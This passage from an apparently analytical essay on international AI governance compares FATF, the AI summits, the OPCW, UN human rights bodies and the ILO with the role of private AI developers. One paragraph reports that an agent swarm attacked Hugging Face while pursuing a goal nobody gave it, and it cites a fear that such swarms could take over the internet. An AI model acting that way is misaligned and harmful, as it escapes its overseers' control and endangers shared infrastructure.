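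The system can be criticized as unfair. Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* cites the argument that richer countries still largely drive the agenda. FATF changed its listing criteria in 2024 and expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the next round (FATF, 2024). Members can be listed too, and FATF has grey-listed both Türkiye and South Africa. But Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia without success, although the members suspended Russia in 2023.

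There is also more evidence that FATF changes laws than that it reduces crime. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had rated effectiveness as low for 84% of the results they examined in the least developed countries. A government under pressure can pass a law much faster than it can train police and bank supervisors to apply it.

### When member control produces action

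| Forum | Who takes part | What a state loses by refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states | Almost nothing | No new treaty since the test ban |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Nearly 130 states | Some goodwill | 13 years to start developing rules |
| Landmine talks in Oslo | States that endorsed a ban | Its influence over the text | A treaty in 14 months, without the largest military powers |
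| FATF | About 40 members | For a listed country, cheaper and easier banking | Many new laws, with uneven effects |

A small membership helps, but it can't explain most of the difference, since the Conference on Disarmament isn't much larger than FATF, and far more countries signed the landmine treaty than belong to either body. Shared interest seems more important. Every finance ministry wants to know about money laundering, even if it is reluctant to examine some of its own banks. The Oslo organizers created a shared interest by admitting as full participants only governments that already accepted the goal.

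Pressure on outsiders also matters, because it means they lose something by refusing. A club of AI powers could, for example, make safety testing a condition for buying advanced chips or using its members' data centres. This might work well on smaller countries, but the United States and China would be much harder to pressure from outside, and each would have a veto inside the club.

### AI summits and their hosts

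Governments have discussed frontier AI mainly at a series of summits with no permanent secretariat. The host chooses the theme, invites the guests and leads the drafting, so the agenda changes with the host.

| Summit | Host's emphasis | Governments' main text | Notable absences from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers |
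| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action, including investment and public-interest AI | Statement by about 60 signatories | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact, especially on development | Declaration by more than 80 countries and organizations | None of the leading AI powers |

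Britain used the first AI summit to get the United States and China to acknowledge, in the same document, that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. France wanted to attract investment and widen the agenda. India wanted computing power, data and useful applications for poorer countries. Both changes of theme were reasonable, because most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and many have more reason to worry about being left out of the technology.

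Governments and companies did not fully keep earlier promises, however. In Seoul, ministers promised to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for Paris. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and in September 2026 the Call for Control still called for action on undefined ones. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by the Paris summit explaining which risks they would consider intolerable, and the number of companies later rose to 20. About a dozen had published frameworks by March 2025. The next host had no duty to ask the remaining companies why they were late, and no secretariat existed to put the question on the agenda.

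One commitment governments made at Bletchley, to support an international scientific report on AI safety, lasted through every change of summit theme. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, led the report, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain had given the report a chair, a staff and money, so the work did not depend on the next host's interest.

Hosts can also put a subject back on the agenda. Emmanuel Macron, who had played down catastrophic risk in February 2025, hosted the November 2026 summit that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. This flexibility is useful when circumstances change quickly, but it is poorly suited to following up a commitment that takes three years to carry out.

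### A partnership absorbed and a hotline for two

The Global Partnership on AI was meant to be more permanent. France and Canada first proposed an international panel modelled on the IPCC in 2018. The United States resisted, fearing it would lead to heavy regulation. It joined only in 2020, when 14 countries and the EU launched a looser partnership for practical projects. Experts worked on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, while a council of ministers set the general direction. In July 2024, the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI, creating a group of 44 countries under the old name. The merger gave the work an established secretariat and ended some duplication. It also left the partnership inside an organization that decides by consensus and does not include China.

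The United States and China have held their most sensitive AI discussions bilaterally. When their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions on technology. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In autumn 2026, the two countries agreed on a bilateral hotline.

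A hotline between two governments needs no plenary or published agenda, and governments that distrust each other may share more in private. But either may well prefer to say nothing if one of its own companies is to blame for an incident. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A third country whose hospitals or power grid were at risk would have no right to use the line or to know that it had been used.

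## How states limit independent bodies, and whether independence improves results

A reluctant state usually cannot stop a body with independent staff or experts just by withholding its agreement, so governments use other means. They can replace the body's head, restrict its funding, let its mandate expire, narrow its terms of reference, or leave it.

The rights in a body's founding texts make it independent on paper, but its independence in practice depends on whether its officials can use those rights without a government stopping or punishing them. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the head of the OPCW, the agency that carries it out, from taking instructions from any government. Governments still removed the agency's head in 2002 and barely explained why.

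### The means of control

Governments can influence an organization by choosing its head, and fixed terms let them choose again every few years. In April 2002, the IPCC's member governments replaced its chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson, after the United States had backed another candidate. The rules allowed this because his term was over.

Funding gives governments continuous influence over international organizations. Members owe some contributions under a fixed formula, but others are voluntary, and donors can earmark those for projects they like. Earmarking can change an organization's agenda without a vote, because a programme that no donor funds may never start. Voluntary contributions have long supplied most of WHO's budget. In 2022 its members agreed to raise their mandatory dues in stages, partly to give it more freedom to follow its own priorities.

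A short mandate makes it easier for governments to close a body, because they only have to block its renewal. In 2015, the UN Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in autumn 2017, and the team closed. If the mandate had run until the Council ended it, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the other permanent members to close the team. The UN AI Panel faces a milder version of this risk at its 2027 review.

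Withdrawal is the most drastic way for a state to limit an independent body, but the state loses its vote. The United States left WHO in January 2026. WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, largely because it expected to lose American money. States can also damage a body they don't belong to, as the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court show.

### The removal of José Bustani

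José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the member states reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. But in February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale.

Bustani defended himself to the member states in a speech published as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). He said his critics also blamed him for trying to bring Iraq into the convention, although his mandate was to seek every country's membership. He had insisted that inspectors get the same access everywhere, and said Washington had rejected his offer of an independent inquiry. The United States paid 22% of the budget, according to Brugger (2002) in Arms Control Today. Bustani told delegates that it had so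 far paid half of its €12 million share for that year, and asked whether the rest was too high a price for independence.

The United States tried to remove him twice, under different voting rules.

| | Executive Council, March 2002 | All member states, 22 April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Call on Bustani to resign | Dismiss him at once |
| In favour | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
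| Votes needed | 28, two-thirds of all 41 members | 37, two-thirds of those voting for or against |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

Abstentions helped Bustani keep his post in March but not in April, because the voting rules differed. Under the Council's rule in March, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against dismissal, whereas the full membership's rule in April ignored abstentions. According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002), Britain, Germany, Japan and India voted for dismissal, France abstained, and Brazil, China and Russia were among the seven opponents. The 48 votes for dismissal came from a third of the organization's 145 members, and the Council's rule would have required 97.

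The only reason the resolution gave was "lack of confidence" in him. The British government told parliament that the organization needed someone who could "enjoy the full confidence of all states parties" (Hansard (2002)). By that standard, any large contributor could make a director-general unfit for office by announcing it had lost confidence in him.

Critics thought that Washington objected to his independence, according to the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*. Iraq later became the explanation that attracted the most attention, because the United States invaded it eleven months after the vote, citing illegal weapons. If Iraq had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW would have sent its own inspectors. That gives Washington a plausible motive but does not prove that Iraq was the main reason.

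Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international organizations. The OPCW argued that a political decision by its highest body was outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. The judges called the reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague" and found that Bustani had no fair procedure for answering them. They held that allowing governments to dismiss the head of an organization at will would expose officials to pressure and political change. They did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct after a fair hearing.

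The judges awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had held it for almost a year. The OPCW clearly lost the case, but the ruling left in place the change of leadership the United States had wanted. The money came from the organization's budget, so the governments that had voted to dismiss him shared the cost with those that had opposed it.

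The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* described the dismissal as the first of its kind at a UN agency, although the OPCW is a separate organization that works with the UN. The article also reported concern about Washington's power over officials who displease it. It is hard to measure how cautious later heads became. The OPCW's later findings against Syria suggest that the removal did not make its staff permanently timid, although the United States strongly supported that inquiry.

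### Norms that no government had requested

The UN Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights was a body of 26 independent experts that advised the Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments. In 1998 the experts set up a working group on multinational companies, and the group began drafting rules for them. Some participants thought the group had exceeded its mandate, according to its report (United Nations (2002)).

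The Sub-Commission approved the Norms on 13 August 2003. Weissbrodt and Kruger (2003), in *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises*, called them a "landmark step" in holding businesses accountable. Weissbrodt was not a neutral judge, as he was a member of the Sub-Commission and had led the drafting. The Norms set out duties for companies themselves and provided for the UN to monitor them. This was a considerable change, because human rights treaties mostly bind governments, which then regulate companies.

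Two international business federations argued that the Norms would undermine human rights, business and development (IOE and ICC, 2004). Amnesty International's *Report of the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights* (2004) transmitted a statement of support from 194 civil society groups.

The governments on the Commission took a middle course in April 2004. Britain, Japan, Mexico and South Africa were among the sponsors of the first draft of their decision, the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Responsibilities of transnational corporations and related business enterprises* (2004). The draft thanked the experts for "useful elements and ideas" but stated that the Norms had no mandate and no legal standing. The Commission adopted a revised version without a vote, and its parent body, the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), confirmed it in July. The final decision stated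 that the Commission had not requested the Norms, which "as a draft proposal, had no legal standing" (ECOSOC (2004)). It also told the experts not to monitor companies.

However, the same decision called the subject a priority and asked the UN human rights office to report on existing standards for companies, including the Norms. The experts had therefore put the subject on the governments' agenda, even though the governments refused to adopt their text.

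The Commission also repeated an earlier rule that the experts must seek approval before starting anything except studies and research, according to the United Nations' *Annotations to the Provisional Agenda* (2004). They even needed approval to request information from governments. In 2000, the Commission had already barred them from adopting resolutions on particular countries, so these restrictions did not begin with the dispute over companies.

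The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organization, defended the experts' right of initiative in *The norms on transnational corporations and the role of the Sub-Commission* (2004). It pointed out that the Sub-Commission had developed declarations on minorities and forced disappearances, which the General Assembly later adopted. It also argued that governments had little reason to stop the experts from making proposals, since governments could reject any of them. But a rejected text can still embarrass governments that oppose it, and campaigners can quote it as the view of a UN body.

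In 2006, the Human Rights Council replaced the Commission, and it later gave the Sub-Commission's advisory role to a new committee of 18 independent experts. Members of this Advisory Committee serve in a personal capacity, but they have almost no power to set the agenda. Under the Council's 2007 rules, the committee gives advice only when the Council requests it, and it may suggest further research only within the scope of work that the Council has set. It may not adopt resolutions or decisions, and it meets for at most ten working days a year unless the Council approves more. When the experts discussed their procedures, one noted that they could not even use the words "decision" and "resolution" (UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Advisory Committee discusses its rules* (2008)).

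Governments returned to the subject of companies in 2005, when the Commission asked the Secretary-General to appoint a special representative. He chose the political scientist John Ruggie, who set the Norms aside and spent six years consulting governments, companies and campaigners. Ruggie's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights restate governments' duty to protect people from abuses by companies, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and call for remedies for victims. They create no new obligations in international law. The Human Rights Council endorsed them by consensus in June 2011, and they later influenced national and European laws on how companies check for abuses in their supply chains.

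The state mandate clearly helped Ruggie, because governments had asked for his work and renewed it. But he also proposed much less than the Norms did and consulted business more widely, so the comparison cannot show how the Norms would have fared if governments had requested them. It also cannot show whether governments would have appointed Ruggie if the experts had not first produced a text that many governments disliked.

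### Counting independence

Political scientists have tried to compare many organizations by scoring them on the same scale. In *The Independence of International Organizations*, Haftel and Thompson (2006) complained that scholars often assumed such bodies were independent without measuring it. They identified design features that give a body independence and used them to score 30 regional economic organizations. They found no support for the idea that larger organizations are more independent. The scores measure rules, so an organization with a strong treaty and a powerless secretariat could still score well. Regional economic organizations may also be a poor guide to a global AI body.

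*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) covers 72 organizations as they stood in 2010. Its measure of delegation, which is close to agenda-setting power, records whether the secretariat can take the initiative in areas such as proposing policy, drafting the budget, and admitting and suspending members. The paper measures majority voting separately and finds almost no correlation between the two (0.02). For instance, the International Maritime Organization has extensive majority voting but a weak secretariat, while the Andean Community in South America has the reverse.

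Organizations with more members or a wider range of policies tend to give their secretariats more initiative. A secretariat can typically take the initiative in one or two areas if its organization has a single policy, and in four or five if it has 20. Secretariats have less initiative where one member is much more powerful than the rest. A global AI body would have many members but a narrow subject and at least one dominant power, so these patterns don't clearly predict how much initiative its secretariat would have. The study's main factors explain only about a quarter of the differences in delegation, and it does not examine whether secretariats use their rights or achieve anything with them.

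Staff of existing international organizations often help to design new ones. Tana Johnson's *Organizational Progeny* (2014) finds, in a sample of about 180 organizations, that governments tend to have weaker formal means of control over those that such staff helped to design. This is relevant to AI because UN officials are likely to help draft any proposal for a new institution. However, the staff may not have won this independence against governments' wishes, since governments may leave more of the design to officials when they care less about keeping control.

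Ranjit Lall is the only one of these scholars to test directly whether independence improves results. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), he argues that governments are a greater problem than independent officials. Earlier critics had argued that such officials serve the public badly because they pursue bigger budgets and more influence, or become attached to their own rules. In his account, governments agree on a common purpose when they create a body, but later each has reasons to bend it towards national interests. An independent staff can hold the body to its original purpose.

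Lall studied 53 organizations, more than three-quarters of which work on economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. For performance, he used ratings by five donor governments, mainly Britain and Australia, of whether each body met its goals, spent money well and responded to the people it affected. He then scored independence on six indicators:

- whether staff propose policies
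- whether staff draft the budget
- whether staff prepare the governing body's agenda
- whether governments decide by majority vote
- how much of the body's contributions come from sources other than governments
- how much of its income it earns itself

He scored each organization's independence once from its formal rules and once from its actual practice, using its accounts and a survey that the heads of all 53 answered. Greater independence in practice was associated with better performance in five of his six main statistical models. Formal independence had no significant relationship with performance in any of them.

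The correlation between independence on paper and in practice was only 0.35, so the rules account for about 12% of the variation in practice. Lall calls the correlation statistically insignificant, although 0.35 would be significant by the usual test with 53 organizations. The rules therefore seem to matter somewhat, but a treaty that grants independence is a poor guide to how independent a body will be in practice.

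Lall found that bodies were more independent in practice when they worked closely with charities, businesses or other organizations, and when their work was highly technical. Partners can lobby governments or offer money, and governments find it harder to interfere in work they do not fully understand. His later book, *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), develops the argument with detailed comparisons of food and health organizations.

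His measures have several weaknesses. All the raters are rich countries, although their ratings broadly agree with surveys that include developing countries. Heads of organizations may exaggerate how much their staff decide. Only three of the six indicators concern agenda-setting, so a body could score well because it votes by majority or has private donors. WHO received more than half of its contributions from non-state sources in 2009–11. This raises its score, even though private foundations can earmark money just as governments can.

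### Which comes first, independence or results?

Even with perfect measures, a comparison at one point in time would not show that independence improves performance. Donors may give more freedom to bodies that already perform well. Private donors may also prefer these bodies, which would directly raise the bodies' independence scores on Lall's index. Governments may interfere less in bodies whose work threatens no one important, and such work may also be easier to do well.

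A hypothetical example shows how large this last effect could be. Suppose ten organizations have easy tasks and meet 80% of their goals, ten have hard tasks and meet 30%, and independence makes no difference to any of them. If governments leave eight of the easy-task organizations independent but only two of the hard-task ones, the independent organizations will meet an average of 70% of their goals and the others 40%.

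| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average share of goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bodies | 8 | 2 | 70% |
| Controlled bodies | 2 | 8 | 40% |

The independent bodies appear far better, even though making a controlled body independent would change nothing. A comparison would instead understate the value of independence if governments created independent bodies mainly for disputes they could not settle themselves, because those bodies would then have the hardest tasks.

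Lall tries to reduce the problem by comparing similar organizations. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) and Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) both work on food security, with similar memberships and about 4,000 staff each. The British and Australian ratings placed the WFP among the best performers and the FAO among the worst. But donors can count the results of emergency food deliveries within months, while advice to governments on agriculture may take years to show any effect.

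A better test would compare the same organization before and after its independence changed. WHO's alarms over SARS, before the 2005 International Health Regulations, and COVID-19, after them, allow one such comparison, but one organization's response to two different diseases is weak evidence either way.

*Decision-making in international organizations*, a study of thirty bodies between 1980 and 2011, comes closer to such a test because it covers many years. It links majority voting with better performance in making decisions. Delegation to staff also helped, but mainly where campaigners, companies and other outside groups had more access to the organization. This fits Lall's finding about partners, though an organization can adopt more decisions without solving more problems.

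Research since 2024 does not seem to have settled whether independence causes better results. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) examines why governments delegate more authority to informal bodies, which they often choose because the design limits how much they can delegate. It may help explain why the AI summits do or do not acquire a permanent staff, but it does not test whether a staff with more freedom would produce better results.

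## How private AI developers change the comparison

An independent body can keep its head, its budget and its mandate and still know too little to choose its subjects well. Some people who work on AI governance expect an international AI body to have this problem, because private companies build the technology. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- International bodies in other fields dealt with things that states owned or licensed, so governments could supply the facts.
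- The most capable AI models, and most of the knowledge of what they can do, are in the hands of a few companies.
- Neither governments nor an independent body can therefore set an informed agenda for AI without those companies.

Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow or stop AI lies with "a handful of AI companies" and the few governments that host them. If the argument is right, who may start a procedure matters less, because neither a government nor an international official would know when to start one.

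### Private firms under older treaties

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Civilian nuclear power did begin under state control, since a 1946 American law gave the government ownership of nearly all nuclear material and the plants that produced it. But Congress opened reactors to private companies in 1954, and IAEA inspectors now routinely visit privately owned power stations in Japan and elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers thousands of commercial plants that make products such as pesticides and plastics, and OPCW inspectors visit more than 200 of them in a normal year. Private firms also made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and DuPont, an American company, produced about a quarter of the world's supply in the 1980s.

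Governments licensed or supervised these firms, and that difference matters more than private ownership. A company can't run a reactor without giving a national regulator its designs, and a chemical firm has to declare its production to a national authority, which passes the figures on to the OPCW. Governments got this information by requiring companies to report it, and they could do the same with AI developers.

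On 2 August 2026, the EU began applying most of its AI Act, including the controls on general-purpose models, according to Mediafax's *AI-ul ajunge pe masa Consiliului de Securitate al ONU*. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents or test a model itself without a complaint from a member government, and a panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a model.

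The premise holds up better as a claim about what outsiders can check for themselves. Inspectors can weigh nuclear fuel, and scientists can detect banned gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned ozone-destroying gas had been rising since about 2012, although governments had declared almost no production. Measurements from South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An unreleased AI model leaves no such trace. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and the centre's power consumption gives a rough idea of how much computing it does, but neither shows what the models can do.

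### What outsiders know about frontier models

The second premise is much stronger. The UN AI Panel is only allowed to analyse existing research, and much of it comes from the companies. The Panel warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's own claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or organizations close to them, such as benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. They want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this, which would help readers but wouldn't give the Panel better evidence.

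Four Panel members work mainly for technology companies, which gives the Panel some direct knowledge of how developers work. It also creates possible conflicts of interest that outsiders can't judge, because the Panel published no declarations of its members' interests with the report. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts such declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. Four members can't control a report that 40 people sign. A more likely problem is that their employers forbid them to share what they know about unreleased models.

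The gap is smaller for models already on sale, because any laboratory can pay to test them. It is widest before release, when a warning would be most useful, and for anything that goes wrong inside a company during training.

In autumn 2026, two leading developers gave some outside evaluators inside access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

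The law gives bank examiners their access, so a bank can't choose them or send them away. Anthropic compared its evaluators to examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but the developers chose these evaluators. OpenAI also had to agree to what they would examine, so the companies keep much of the control over what is studied. A month's delay could extend past the decision to release a model, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse such a delay. An international body would have no right of its own to the results.

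### What a home government can compel

The argument's conclusion goes too far because it leaves out what a company's home government can do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026), Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline on 12 June 2026 to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. It did so even though it thought the government's concern about a potential security issue did not justify this. Tucker and colleagues describe the order as an export-control directive from the Commerce Department and say the suspension was worldwide and lasted 18 days. The government then lifted it, also at its own discretion and without any procedure set out in law.

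The episode shows that Washington did not need the company's consent to act. It is weaker evidence that governments can set an informed agenda by themselves, because switching a model off takes far less knowledge than deciding which of its abilities deserve study. Officials had one specific concern, and the company disputed how serious it was. No outside body had the standing to examine the evidence and say who was right.

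Other governments could only ask for access. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France a few days after the shutdown and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron was glad American officials saw the danger but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". His main argument, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, was that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment.

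AI companies hold most of the knowledge, and their home governments hold most of the power to compel them. Everyone else, including an international body, needs the cooperation of one or the other. This affects the choice between procedures that states start and procedures that the body starts itself. A procedure that any of 190 governments can start offers little protection if only one or two of them can find out that something is wrong.

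### Companies raise the alarm

Companies have also started to set the agenda themselves. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves AI models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that an attack on Hugging Face that summer had shown how a swarm of agents can pursue a goal nobody gave it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

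Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take the first step alone. The second would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

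Within days of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. When Norway and Finland launched their Call for Control on 21 September, it referred to warnings from executives as well as scientists, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The companies had therefore done what the head of WHO does when declaring an emergency, but without any legal power. Amodei's essay was only one of several causes, along with a series of AI break-ins over the summer and a former Anthropic researcher's widely noticed warning on 8 September.

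The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were not persuaded. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a blog post by the commentator Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump could ignore the warning as easily as governments ignored the WHO's in February 2020.

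A company's warning also raises suspicions that a public official's would not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's text gives this objection some support, since it presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But in a later essay he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His motives don't settle whether the danger is real, but they are a good reason for someone else to check the evidence and draft the remedy.

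At the G7 meeting in June, Altman likewise told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He asked for an international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council (The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*). Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. The US representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

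The executives spoke at that meeting because France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had convened it, but they could not put a draft resolution before the Council or vote on one. Oweke, who helped negotiate the UN AI Panel's mandate, told Stokel-Walker that companies had urged governments to act together but had not shown up "in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. Companies do have other ways to take part in the UN's work on AI. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a commission on AI in July 2026. Its more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

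### A code for Washington and a call from Paris

Six days after the Council meeting, the companies went beyond raising an alarm and supplied the text of a pact with the White House. At a state dinner for Xi Jinping, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and discussed AI regulation with him. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor that relies on an unnamed source, traces the idea for the pact to a conversation Zuckerberg had there. *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026) reports that he then discussed a set of principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and sent a draft to other executives. Trump released it on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new official term for AI.

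Under the accord, each developer sets up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee all this. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). However, the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

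If Gold's source is right, private companies held something like the power to propose. They chose the subject, wrote the draft and decided when to offer it, and the president accepted it. Their draft included auditors but no public inspector, and it put the companies' own boards at the top of the system. The alternative was no federal code, so even someone who wanted strict rules had reason to welcome this one. But a voluntary code can make a law seem less urgent.

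Six weeks later, France produced a rather different text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which both governments and companies signed. It came out of a meeting on 9 November that Macron held in Paris and online with about 50 heads of government, executives, researchers and experts (NDTV (2026)). Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduced the Canadian prime minister's office's list of six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. Japan isn't on that list, but its prime minister took part in the meeting, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts it as an endorser.

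| | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Outside checks | An external auditor for each company | Independent evaluation, including of misuse and loss of control |
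| Sharing information | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards | A public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments, and warnings of serious incidents |
| Legal force | None | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), and Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Companies can evidently choose which voluntary texts to sign, and a text that needs every company's signature can include only commitments that the least willing company will accept.

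The companies promised in Paris to report known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. If they all keep these promises, the repository would be useful, because a standard format would let readers compare the companies' models. But the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would "never work" without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

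The Paris Call gave companies less say than governments over what to discuss. Macron chose the date and the guests. At least eight of the ten companies had been at the working lunch he hosted for the G7 in June, and several of them are not frontier developers, including Synthesia, which makes video avatars. But the signatories declared that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, which comes close to the argument that governments can't set the agenda without the developers.

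Amodei (2026) has since outlined a possible American law, in November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and a slower pace for the most capable models. Congress is free to change or ignore the outline, because no rule gives a company's text special protection from amendment.

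### Employers' votes in the International Labour Organization

Governments gave private interests a vote when they founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 to set standards for working conditions. Its Governing Body has 56 regular members: 28 represent governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. The Governing Body sets the agenda of the annual International Labour Conference, which adopts treaties on subjects such as child labour. A government can object to an item, but the Conference can keep it by a two-thirds vote. Employer and worker representatives, who take no orders from governments, therefore help decide what the ILO's 187 member states discuss.

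At the Conference, each country has four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, each of whom votes individually. A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, employers hold a quarter of the votes and need just over a third to block a treaty. They can't do this alone, but they need only just over a sixth of the government delegates to join them.

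Through this system, the ILO learns early what a rule would cost and how firms might evade it, but employers can also use the system to obstruct. In 2012, the employers' and workers' groups were in dispute over whether an ILO treaty protects the right to strike. The Conference's compliance committee relies on the two groups to agree on which countries it will examine, and that year it examined none. In November 2023, the Governing Body referred the dispute to the International Court of Justice over the employers' objections.

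Votes for AI developers would be harder to justify than votes for employers in the ILO. The ILO's employer delegates represent national federations of firms of every kind, and workers have the same number of seats. An AI body would have perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, each voting on rules for its own products. It's also unclear who should hold the seats that balance theirs, since the people an AI model might harm have no equivalent of a trade union.

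### Industry experts on the Montreal Protocol's panels

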